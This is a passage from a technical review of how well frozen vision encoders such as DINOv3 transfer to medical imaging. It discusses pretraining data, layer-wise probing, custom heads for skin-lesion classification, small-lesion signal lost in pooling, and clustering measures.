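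DINOv3's features classify other natural images well partly because of how Meta selected the pretraining images. In shorter training runs, Siméoni and colleagues compared their final mixture with a raw sample of the same Instagram pool. Accuracy on iNaturalist was 70.1% with the raw sample and 87.0% with the mixture, while accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. The mixture included pictures retrieved for their similarity to chosen datasets, so these benchmarks may overstate how well DINOv3 would do on subjects that the selection did not target.

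DINOv3 can also do poorly on ordinary photographs, for reasons largely unrelated to how photographic the images look. It scored 87.5% on traffic signs and 86.3% on one set of company logos, where Perception Encoder scored 94.8% and 99.0%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the gap to DINOv3's training without text, which makes the shapes of letters harder to learn. On a test that groups pictures by income, DINOv3 scored 90.9 for the highest group and 69.6 for the lowest.

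### ImageNet weights in medicine, 2019 to 2021

Medical researchers debated the value of natural-image pretraining well before DINOv3. Raghu and colleagues compared the standard practice of fine-tuning from ImageNet weights with training the same networks from random weights. They used one dataset of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays, each with around 200,000 images.

Starting from ImageNet weights made little difference. On the retina task, detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist, ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 96.4% when training started from random weights and 96.7% when it started from ImageNet weights. (Several of these studies give AUROC as a percentage, so 96.4% means 0.964.) A simple network with about a twentieth as many weights reached 95.8% either way, although it was far worse than ResNet-50 at classifying ImageNet images. On the chest X-rays, starting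 from ImageNet weights slightly raised ResNet-50's average AUROC for two findings and slightly lowered it for three.

With only 5,000 retina images for training, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. It raised the scores of two smaller networks by 0.3 points or less, and both of those networks outperformed ResNet-50 when all three started from random weights. Raghu and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent benefit came from using a network too large for the amount of data.

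Two years later, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues at Google (2021) argued in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* that ImageNet had been too small. They pretrained ResNets with between 24 million and 380 million weights on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million labelled natural images. They then fine-tuned the networks on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and compared them with a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

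The largest network with the most pretraining data beat that baseline by 1.2 points of AUROC on mammograms, 1.2 on chest X-rays and 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions. It could match the baseline with 62%, 41% and 30% of the training data, respectively. On images from other countries or hospitals, the gains rose to 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points, of which 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 came from using more pretraining images. Most of the gain on skin images therefore came from the larger network and changes to its design.

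The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raghu and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with no pretraining, whereas Mustafa and colleagues compared it with pretraining on larger datasets and did not report results for a network trained from random weights. ImageNet pretraining could add little on a large medical dataset while pretraining on a collection ten times the size of ImageNet adds a point or two. Increasing the pretraining set from 14 million to 300 million images brought little further improvement.

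*A Systematic Benchmarking Analysis of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Hosseinzadeh Taher, Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) compared ImageNet weights with random weights as starting points for a ResNet-50. The results suggest that the benefit of ImageNet weights depends heavily on the size of the medical dataset. They raised AUROC by 0.5 points on CheXpert and 1.4 points on ChestX-ray14, both large sets of chest X-rays. On a small set of X-rays for detecting tuberculosis, they raised it from 89.0% to 95.6%, and further pretraining on ChestX-ray14 raised it to 98.5%.

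All three of these studies fine-tuned the whole network, so they did not test how well pretrained features work when frozen. Training could overwrite any feature that didn't help with diagnosis. A tie between ImageNet and random weights shows that 200,000 labelled images are enough to learn good features from either starting point, but the ImageNet features may still have been good. If Raghu and colleagues had frozen both networks, the random one would almost certainly have done much worse.

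When initialising with pretrained weights improves training, the gain may not come from the pretrained features. Raghu and colleagues found that new random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones also sped up training considerably. A hospital that plans to freeze its encoder therefore needs evidence from frozen encoders rather than fine-tuned ones.

### DINOv3 on medical images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*. They froze three of the smaller DINOv3 encoders (S, B and L) and trained heads for many kinds of medical image. For CT, which produces a stack of X-ray cross-sections, they encoded each slice separately and averaged the features. They cut pathology slides, which are too large to encode whole, into small tiles and trained a head to assign each tile a weight.

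The table compares the best DINOv3 result for each task with that of a strong specialised method. The first four tasks are classification, and the last two are segmentation, in which the head outlines structures instead of naming them.

| Task | Measure | DINOv3 | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | AUROC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
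| Chest CT, 18 abnormalities | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph node slides, cancer | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Electron microscopy, neurons | Variation of information (lower is better) | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |
| Whole-body PET/CT, tumours | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |

On chest X-rays, DINOv3 performs about as well as BiomedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on 15 million medical images and captions from research articles. Both score well below the AUROC of 0.823 that *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* reports on the same 14-finding collection after fine-tuning. On CT, DINOv3 clearly outperforms CT-CLIP, which was pretrained on only about 50,000 scans. This shows that DINOv3's features are useful for CT, but an encoder pretrained on more CT data might do better.

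Among classification tasks, natural-image features fail most clearly on pathology. UNI and CONCH, two encoders pretrained on pathology images, both score above 0.96 at detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. DINOv3 scores 0.840, no better than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which scores 0.842. On slides from hospitals that supplied no training slides, classification heads on UNI features were 93.7% accurate, while those on DINOv3 features were between 71% and 76% accurate.

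The scores for electron microscopy and PET look even worse, but they are harder to interpret. Variation of information measures how much two ways of dividing an image into regions disagree, and is zero when they match. Dice measures how much a predicted outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 100. The specialised methods for both tasks were segmentation networks trained in full, whereas only a small head was trained with DINOv3, which must explain some of the gap. Even on ten segmentation tasks with CT and MRI scans, DINOv3-B scored 3 to 12 points below nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network.

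PET (positron emission tomography) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The tracer is usually a form of sugar that tumours take up quickly. On a second PET/CT dataset, of head and neck tumours, DINOv3-S reached a Dice of 40.1, below the best of the trained networks (55.9) but above another (30.0). With the CT scans alone, every DINOv3 encoder scored zero on both datasets. Tumours may be hard to see on CT without PET, but the heads may also have failed to train properly. These results show that this combination of frozen encoder and small head works badly for outlining tumours, but they provide little evidence about whether the features could support a diagnosis from PET.

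A larger encoder helped on some tasks but not on others. On the neurons, moving from DINOv3-S to DINOv3-L cut the error from 3.94 to 1.78. On the pathology slides, DINOv3-B did worse than DINOv3-S, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.840. On chest X-rays, the smallest and largest of the three encoders differed by less than 0.01.

### Three views of the fetal brain

Sonographers measure a fetus's head on standard cross-sections of the brain. Conti, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability*, tested whether DINOv3 features could distinguish three of these, the transthalamic, transventricular and transcerebellar planes. The planes lie close together and share many landmarks. The transventricular plane is the hardest to identify because it resembles both others.

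Conti and colleagues compared Meta's DINOv3 weights with weights trained with the same self-supervised method on 188,000 fetal ultrasound images. They froze both sets of encoders, trained linear classifiers on features from the last four blocks, and chose the settings using validation images. The table gives F1 for each plane and an average weighted by the number of images per plane.

| Encoder and pretraining data | Transthalamic | Transventricular | Transcerebellar | Weighted average |
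|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, natural images | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| ViT-S, ultrasound | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B, natural images | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B, ultrasound | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L, natural images | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ViT-L, ultrasound | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With the two larger natural-image encoders, the classifier almost never identified the transventricular plane correctly. In the largest encoder, pretraining on ultrasound instead raised the F1 for this plane from 0.13 to 0.66, which makes the frozen features usable but not accurate enough for a clinic to rely on. The natural-image ViT-B scored only 0.52 even after fine-tuning.

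The ultrasound collection contained few brain images. About 95% of it came from sweeps across the mother's abdomen in a study of fetal abdominal size, and only about 1,100 images had a brain label. The encoder therefore had little chance to learn the three planes during pretraining. It probably benefited from learning the general appearance of ultrasound, including speckle, shadows and tissue boundaries.

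### Does visual distance explain the pattern?

Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 works on medical images that resemble natural ones. In their account, pretraining on photographs of objects produces features for shape and structure, which carry over to X-rays and CT scans because these show anatomy. They suggest the features carry over less well to pathology, which depends on the fine texture of cells, to electron microscopy, which depends on even finer detail, and to PET, which shows metabolism that photographs don't capture.

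This explanation is weak because Liu and colleagues never measured how similar each type of image was to photographs. They described which images were similar after seeing which tasks went well, and other descriptions are just as reasonable. Stained pathology slides cause trouble even though they are closer to photographs than chest X-rays are, judged by colour and how the image is made. The slides are colour pictures taken in visible light, while chest X-rays are grey images made by passing X-rays through the body.

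Endoscopy is another awkward case, because an endoscope is an ordinary colour camera inside the body. DINOv3-B classified 77.7% of frames from a swallowed capsule camera correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.55 over 11 classes. The best specialised network scored 99.3% and 0.98. But six older methods in the same comparison scored 56% to 67%, so the published tests may not have been equally hard.

Siméoni and colleagues ran a more direct experiment with satellite images, which have different textures, noise and viewpoints from web photographs. They trained a second 7-billion-weight DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images and froze both encoders. Across six classification tasks, such as identifying types of land cover, the web encoder averaged 81.6% and the satellite encoder 81.1%. The satellite encoder was better at estimating the height of trees in France, with an average error of 2.02 metres compared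 with 2.17. It was also 4 points better at classifying the causes of deforestation. The web encoder had more than three times as many pretraining images and trained for longer, which may have compensated for the images being less relevant. Still, the large visual difference reduced its performance very little on most of these tasks.

PET provides evidence on the other side. De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv2 for PET*, compared three small vision transformers pretrained with the DINOv2 method:

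- the original DINOv2, with 142 million natural images
- OmniRad, with 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound slices
- their own PET encoder, with 16,776 flattened views of 4,194 PET scans

One study froze three image encoders, including a PET encoder, and trained the same heads on each. The PET encoder outlined prostate cancer better than both of the others in all 30 comparisons across different amounts of training data. When the task was to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, its AUROC was 0.055 higher with a tenth of the labels, but the encoders did not differ significantly with all the labels, which came from about 1,700 patients.

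The classification result changes how the PET failure should be interpreted. Natural-image features evidently contain enough information to separate normal from abnormal scans, but training a head to use it takes more labelled patients. For outlining tumours, more labels did not close the gap within the range tested. Liu and colleagues tested only segmentation on PET, so their results could not have shown this difference between the two tasks.

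OmniRad did no better than DINOv2 despite training on medical images, and De Maeyer and colleagues conclude from this that PET is hard because it shows function instead of structure. That is plausible, but OmniRad also had about a hundredth as many pretraining images as DINOv2, and these may have been more relevant but too few to give it an advantage. The PET encoder also received scans in the form it was built for, while the other two received a rescaled version copied into three colour channels. The experiment supports matching the encoder to the type of image, but it doesn't show which difference between PET and photographs matters most.

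The amount of pretraining data cannot explain the PET encoder's success, because it was trained on roughly 8,500 times fewer images than DINOv2. Mustafa and colleagues also gained little from using more than 14 million images. The iNaturalist result shows how much the choice of images matters, even when they all come from one source. More pretraining data seems to help mainly when it includes more images relevant to the task.

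Resolution is a simpler explanation, since shrinking an image to fit the encoder removes small details. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* tests this with fine-tuned networks on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections. At 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. At 512 × 512, a DINOv3 vision transformer did better in five of the six adult collections, scoring 82.5% against 80.7% on the largest. Higher resolution helped most with small spots and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, and hardly changed the results for large structures. Increasing it to 1,024 × 1,024 rarely helped, and higher resolution had no clear benefit on the collection of children's X-rays.

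Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit with frozen encoders, whose AUROC on the 14-finding X-rays peaked at 512 × 512. Higher resolution thus seems to add a point or two on chest X-rays. It is unlikely to explain DINOv3's 12-point gap on pathology slides, which the researchers cut into tiles instead of shrinking. It also cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of fetal ultrasound encoder, because Conti and colleagues ran both at 224 × 224. A higher resolution might have improved both, however.

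The fineness of the classes explains differences in performance that visual distance from photographs cannot. All the fetal brain images are ultrasound, so they are about equally far from photographs. Yet the natural-image ViT-S matched its ultrasound counterpart on the transthalamic plane and fell 22 points behind on the transventricular one. Some of this difference may come from the classifier choosing the most common plane whenever it was unsure. Conti and colleagues did not test the natural-image encoders on an easy ultrasound task, such as telling a brain from a thigh bone, which would have shown how much of the difficulty came from using ultrasound images at all.

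Frozen encoders can still separate classes that differ only in fine detail. DINOv3 separates bird species well, though they can be as hard to tell apart as planes of the brain. Its pretraining images showed the differences between bird species, but probably few or none showed the transventricular plane. Learning fine distinctions in one field does not seem to prepare an encoder for those in another. When Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues pretrained on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet, their fine-tuned networks did worse on all four medical classification tasks but better on the three segmentation tasks.

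The explanation that best fits these results is that frozen features do badly when a task depends on fine differences that were rare in the pretraining data, as in pathology and the fetal brain. They do well when coarse differences are enough, or when pretraining included many images that showed the fine ones. How much images differ visually from ordinary photographs is a rough guide, because unusual types of image tend to be rare in web collections. It can mislead a hospital with phone photographs of rashes, which look like ordinary pictures but may differ from one another in ways that few Instagram posts show. Training a linear probe on a few hundred of the hospital's own labelled images would be a better test than their appearance.

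## Useful features outside the final output of the encoder

A linear probe on a few hundred images tests only the features it receives, usually the encoder's final output of one feature list per image. The encoder computes thousands of other lists along the way, and these may contain information missing from the final output. A low score can also come from the limits of a linear head or a shortage of labels.

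Several experiments kept the encoder frozen and changed only which features the head receives and how it combines them. With DINOv3 on images of moles, such changes raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 86.1%. They can also reverse the ranking of two encoders.

### Layers, tokens and pooling

The ViT-B/16 version of DINOv3 cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called a patch token. It adds another list of the same length, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image.

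The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, also called layers. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. This network expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called the activation, and compresses the result back to 768. After the attention step and again after the feedforward network, the block adds the result to the token's previous values, so information from early blocks can reach much later ones.

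A linear probe needs one list of numbers per image. Pooling produces this list from the tokens, usually by keeping only the class token or averaging the patch tokens. Either way, the probe receives 768 numbers, while the last block's patch tokens contain 150,528.

Write T₆(X) and T₁₂(X) for all the tokens after blocks 6 and 12. Each block computes its tokens from those of the block before, so the earlier inequality for R*, the lowest achievable loss, extends to

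R*(pool(T₁₂(X))) ≥ R*(T₁₂(X)) ≥ R*(T₆(X)) ≥ R*(X)

The data processing inequality implies that later blocks and pooling can lose information about the image but never add any. Linear probes still often do better on later blocks, because these separate the classes more cleanly. The inequality applies only to full sets of tokens. The class token alone can contain information after block 12 that it lacked after block 6, because it has since taken in more from the patches.

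### Accuracy from layer to layer

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested which part of a network gives a linear probe the best features. They used a ViT with 86 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. On 11 datasets, they trained a separate logistic regression on the class token at each of eight points in every block. The usual choice is the block's output, after the second addition.

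Odonnat and colleagues found that the last blocks did well on datasets they judged to be close to the pretraining data. On datasets they judged to be further away, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. Earlier work had found that the last layer of such encoders was the best, but Odonnat and colleagues point out that those tests used only ImageNet, which was part of the pretraining data.

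Where in the block the features were taken from also mattered. The table compares the block output with the feedforward activation, each at its best layer. Flowers102 has photographs of 102 kinds of flower, Sketch has drawings of everyday objects, and Speckle Noise has CIFAR-10 pictures with added grain.

| Dataset | Block output | Feedforward activation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.6% | 91.6% |
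| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Speckle Noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Sketch | 33.0% | 34.9% |

The activation is clearly worse on the clean photographs and somewhat better on the noisy pictures and drawings. It has four times as many dimensions as the block output, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the features just before the activation function also have 3,072 dimensions and scored only 59.9% on Speckle Noise and 31.1% on Sketch.

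These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost under distribution shift. Adding grain to CIFAR-10 images lowered the block output's accuracy by 32 points, and switching to the activation recovered fewer than four of them. With this encoder and a linear probe, choosing a better layer and module does little to improve poor accuracy on sketches.

Odonnat and colleagues also had no direct measure of how far each dataset was from the pretraining data, so they ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, treating lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. But a dataset can be hard for other reasons. Heavy grain, for example, removes detail from a picture, which would lower the accuracy of any encoder, including one pretrained on grainy pictures. The experiment shows that later layers do worse on harder datasets, but a shift from the pretraining data is only one possible reason.

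They also probed the network after fine-tuning it on each dataset, and probe accuracy then rose with depth all the way to the last layer. This fits their view that the last layers specialise in whatever the network learned most recently. We can infer little about the size of the shift from this result, though, because fine-tuning directly trains the last layer to separate the new dataset's classes.

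The November 2026 follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, covers 15 encoders and 18 datasets. It replaces "shift" with "transfer difficulty", defined as the average error of a probe on the final block output across all the encoders. The gain from probing the best layer and module instead of the final block output rose with transfer difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

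Part of this correlation arises because easy datasets leave little room for improvement. A DINOv3 model with about 300 million weights already scored 99.7% on Flowers102. On Quickdraw, a collection of doodles, features from the best location raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 68.0%, which removed 18% of the errors. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells and the hardest dataset, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.0%, which removed only 5% of the errors.

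A separate test in the follow-up comes closer to isolating shift, because the researchers set the size of the shift themselves instead of inferring it from accuracy. They trained heads on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures corrupted at three strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, the gain from the best location increased, and that location moved towards earlier layers. However, stronger corruption also makes the pictures harder to recognise. And because the heads were trained on clean pictures, the result concerns deployment shift, not pretraining mismatch.

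These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked each best location by its accuracy on the test images. A hospital would have to choose the location in advance or use separate validation images. The follow-up recommends the activation in the last layer as a fixed choice, which beat the usual output in 64% of 270 comparisons. For encoders of about 300 million weights, the average gain was 2.3 points with the supervised ViT but only 0.4 with DINOv3, which lost 1.8 points on aircraft models. Moving a linear probe is therefore unlikely to help DINOv3 much on ordinary photographs, though it may be worth trying on unusual images.

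The two studies' results also differ on the layer in which the activation is most useful. In the first, its accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers on the harder datasets, but in the follow-up the last layer was most often the best. This may be because the first study used the class token, while the follow-up averaged the patch tokens.

Neural collapse is one proposed reason why later layers are weaker. During training, the features of each class move towards their average, which removes variation within the class that a new task may depend on. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained for a single task, so this explanation may not apply in the same way to DINOv3.

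### Misleading cues in the last layer

Earlier layers can also help when the new images differ from those used to train the head. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze already trained networks and trained a linear head on each layer. In some of their datasets, a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. For instance, most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by recognising the background. The test measures accuracy on the worst-performing group, typically one where the cue points to the wrong label.

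The table shows this worst-group accuracy for ResNets, with heads trained only on the original images. CelebA and MultiCelebA contain photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

On Waterbirds, the last layer still contained the information needed to recognise the birds. When Uselis and Oh trained the heads on images from the shifted distribution instead, the last layer reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. The head trained on the original images had presumably given too much weight to the background, which was easy to detect from the last layer's features. On MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer still led the last layer by 6.3 points after such training, so the last layer had probably lost some useful information, at least in a form that a linear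 head could use.

The gains were much smaller for vision transformers. With heads trained on shifted images, using the best earlier layer changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.3 points on three datasets. Uselis and Oh also used labelled images from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, even when they trained the heads without any. So a hospital would need some labelled images from the new clinic to use this method, and it could use the same images to train a new head.

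### A larger head on images of moles

Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) obtained a much larger improvement in *DDxBasis* by changing both the layer and the head. They froze the ViT-B/16 version of DINOv3 and trained heads to classify the seven diagnoses of the ISIC 2018 competition, whose training images come from HAM10000. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 1,512 official test images.

| Head on frozen DINOv3 | Balanced accuracy |
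|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 71.1% |
| Learned weighting of the last layer's patches | 76.4% |
| Vote of 12 linear probes, one per layer | 76.8% |
| DDxBasis head on its best single layer | 80.0% |
| DDxBasis heads on all 12 layers | 86.1% |

The DDxBasis head works on the patch tokens of each layer separately. It first divides the patches among 12 "slots", each covering one region, such as the edge of the mole or the skin around it. For each region, the head computes the average of the features and their covariance, which measures how they vary together across the patches. The covariance preserves some of the texture, because a region of dark and light patches can have the same average as an evenly coloured one, but its features vary much more.

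Each slot then scores how strongly its pattern is present, from 0 to 1, and multiplies that score by a learned weight for each diagnosis. The head adds up the results over the slots and then over the 12 layers, and predicts the diagnosis with the highest total.

About nine of the 15 points gained came from using this head on a single layer, and the other six from adding up all the layers. The best single layer was in the middle of the network, between layers 6 and 9. Layers at least four apart shared only 37% of their errors, and on 95.9% of the test images at least one layer gave the correct diagnosis.

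Using more features does not by itself improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues concatenated the class tokens of all 12 layers and trained a single linear head on them, balanced accuracy was 69.2%, slightly lower than with the last layer alone. With fewer than 9,000 training images, such a head probably fits chance patterns. Training a separate head for each layer and summing their scores avoids much of this problem.

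The result shows that an encoder can score poorly on a linear probe even when its features can support much better performance. DINOv3 was not pretrained for dermatology, yet its frozen features performed within the range of the best published results on this dataset (85.3% to 87.5%), which came from models trained specifically for skin images.

The 86.1% depends on the head as well as the encoder, however. The DDxBasis heads have 4.3 million trainable weights, about 800 times as many as a linear probe on the class token, and they learn new features from the skin labels. They also need far more storage than the probe if the hospital saves the features to disk. At two bytes per number, the patch tokens from all 12 layers take up 3.6 megabytes per image, or about 36 gigabytes for HAM10000. The class tokens from the last layer take up about 15 megabytes for the whole collection.

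### Why the best encoder depends on the head

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with three other frozen encoders: DINOv2; SAM2, which was trained to outline objects; and MedSigLIP, whose pretraining data included dermatology images. The table shows balanced accuracy on the same skin images.

| Encoder | Linear probe, last layer | DDxBasis head, best layer | DDxBasis heads, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
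| MedSigLIP | 77.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3 | 71.1% | 80.0% | 86.1% |
| DINOv2 | 69.8% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| SAM2 | 50.2% | 75.9% | 80.1% |

MedSigLIP leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with a linear probe, but with the full set of heads it trails DINOv3 by 2.7 points and also falls behind DINOv2. Using the full set also narrows the gap between the best and worst encoders from 27 points to 6. MedSigLIP seems to have most of its useful information about moles in its final output, whereas DINOv3 and especially SAM2 have much of theirs in other layers or in the individual patches.

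DINOv3 overtook MedSigLIP with the larger heads even though it received images of 224 × 224 pixels and MedSigLIP received 448 × 448. The higher resolution may explain part of MedSigLIP's lead with the linear probe, so we can't attribute all of that lead to medical pretraining. DINOv3's lead with the larger heads is less certain than its size suggests. Retraining the heads changed the scores by only about 0.2 points, but a different set of test images could change them more because the rarest diagnoses have few examples.

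Switching from a linear probe to the full heads does not always change which encoder scores higher. On 14 findings in chest X-rays, MedSigLIP had a higher AUROC than DINOv3 with both a linear probe (80.5% against 75.2%) and the full heads (82.5% against 81.3%). On images of bone marrow cells, MedSigLIP led by almost 9 points with a linear probe, but the two were practically tied with the full heads.

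A hospital should therefore compare encoders using the kind of head it plans to deploy. For moles, these results favour MedSigLIP if it wants a simple linear probe and DINOv3 if it can train the larger heads. Huang and colleagues did not test phone photographs of rashes, so their results don't show which encoder is better for those.

These results also weaken some conclusions from studies that used only one kind of head. Guinea-Pérez found that DINOv2 outperformed encoders from the SAM2 family on skin images, but this may be partly because little of SAM2's useful information reaches its final output. Conti and colleagues' natural-image features did badly on the fetal brain even with the last four blocks, but in their largest encoder those blocks are only the final sixth of the network. The middle layers, which worked best on moles, might have done better.

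### Small lesions and pooling

Pooling can hide a small lesion even when its patch tokens show it clearly. Suppose a lesion lies within one patch and raises one of that patch's features by d standard deviations. If the patches vary independently and the encoder averages N of them, the AUROC for detecting the lesion from this feature is

Φ(d / √(2N))

where Φ is the same Gaussian probability as in the earlier worked example. With d = 5, the patch on its own gives an AUROC of almost 1. Averaging 196 patches lowers it to 0.60, and averaging 1,024 patches lowers it to 0.54. A real lesion changes many features at once, which makes it easier to detect, but neighbouring patches also vary together, which makes it harder.

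Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, looked for this effect by planting small changes in X-rays from three collections. They trained linear probes to tell altered from unaltered images using features from five frozen encoders: DINOv2, the largest DINOv3, BiomedCLIP, MedSigLIP and RAD-DINO, which Microsoft pretrained on about 880,000 chest X-rays. For each encoder, they compared three inputs to the probe: the class token, the average of all patch tokens, and the average of only those patch tokens that overlapped the change. MedSigLIP has no class token, so they used its pooled output instead.

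One of the planted changes was a faint grid, 32 pixels wide in a 1,024 × 1,024 image, that imitates the fine scarring of some lung diseases. On the ChestX-ray14 collection, detecting the grid from the class token gave an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.527, close to chance. Averaging all the patches was hardly better, but using only the patches that overlapped the grid gave an AUROC of at least 0.999. Detecting an enlarged heart from the same class tokens gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 on that collection, so a test on large findings would not have revealed the problem.

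The near-perfect scores for local patches are hard to believe for the smallest changes. Muthyala and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.994 to 1.000 from the local patches for a blurred square only 4 pixels wide. But shrinking the X-ray to 224 pixels makes that square less than one pixel wide, and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 given the right part of the image reached only 0.685. When they added changes directly at each encoder's input size, a 4-pixel blur was undetectable from either the class token or the local patches. A flaw in the comparison may explain the high scores. They define the local average only for altered images, and if the unaltered ones were averaged over a different number of patches, a probe could tell the two groups apart without detecting any blur.

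Changes of 16 and 32 pixels at the encoder's own input size give more believable results. AUROC ranged from 0.505 to 0.895 with the class token and from 0.692 to 0.994 with the local patches. The loss from pooling appears to be real, but smaller than in the headline figures.

Tests on real lesions support the same conclusion. ChestX-Det10 is a set of 3,543 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. Muthyala and colleagues trained probes to distinguish boxes containing a lesion from random same-sized regions of X-rays without that kind of lesion. The table shows AUROC for nodules, which typically cover about 0.2% of the image.

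| Encoder | Class token | Average of all patches | Patches in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.964 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
| DINOv3 | 0.756 | 0.737 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.724 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.688 | 0.739 | 0.899 |

The local patches also did better for calcifications, which are smaller, and for masses, which are larger. But the comparison favours the local patches. The random regions could fall outside the lungs, so a probe might get some of its accuracy from telling lung from shoulder. More importantly, radiologists had already found the lesions. In practice, a hospital would need another model to propose regions, and any lesion that model missed would go undetected.

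In a further test, the probes predicted whether an X-ray contained a nodule anywhere, using only the class token and no boxes. RAD-DINO's AUROC was 0.854 for X-rays with larger nodules and 0.611 for those with smaller ones. Smaller nodules are harder to see anyway, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

This loss also affects RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, so pretraining mismatch is not the cause. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same architecture, number of features and kind of training objective. On real nodules, RAD-DINO's class token did better than DINOv2's by 0.11, so X-ray pretraining probably helped, although RAD-DINO's pretraining data may have included some of these X-rays. RAD-DINO still gained 0.13 when the probe received only the patches in the box. On a planted blur 64 pixels wide, its class token did worse than DINOv2's (AUROC 0.537 against 0.611). Replacing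 a general-purpose encoder with a domain-specific one would therefore not solve the problem.

A head can learn which patches to weight more heavily without being given bounding boxes. In Huang and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, such a head raised DINOv3's average AUROC over 14 findings from 75.2% to 79.2%, using the last layer alone. Most of those findings are larger than a nodule, so the average doesn't show how many of the small lesions the head recovered. In dermatology, the benefit should also depend on how the image is framed. A mole that fills a dermoscopic image covers many patches, while a small spot in a phone photograph of a whole forearm may cover only one or two.

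## Whether images of the same class lie close together

The accuracy of a linear probe does not show whether two images of eczema have similar features. This similarity matters if a hospital wants to find past cases that resemble a new one or sort a large unlabelled collection. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, cite a study in which researchers grouped chest X-rays by their features. Among the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, they found a large group of patients with chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a classifier that only detects drains has no diagnostic value.

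### Measures of closeness

A clustering algorithm groups images using their features alone. The best-known one, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes. Only then do researchers compare the groups with the labels. Cluster purity is one way to do so. It gives every cluster the label of its most common class and counts how many images that label fits. Cluster purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 100% when every image has a cluster to itself. Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, corrects for this:

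AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

Here MI is the mutual information between clusters and labels, E is the MI expected from random clusters, and H is the average of the cluster and label entropies. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters.

Neighbour purity, which does not involve clusters, is the share of an image's k nearest images that have the same label, averaged over all images. Kunwor and colleagues use the ten nearest images by cosine similarity. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines a closely related measure, nearest-neighbour accuracy, as the share of images whose label matches the most common label among their k nearest neighbours.

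Neighbour purity depends on how common each class is. Suppose the features have nothing to do with the labels. An image of a class with share p then has neighbours of its own class with probability p, and such images make up a share p of the collection. The purity to expect by chance is therefore the sum of the squared shares. With three classes that make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the images, it is

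0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

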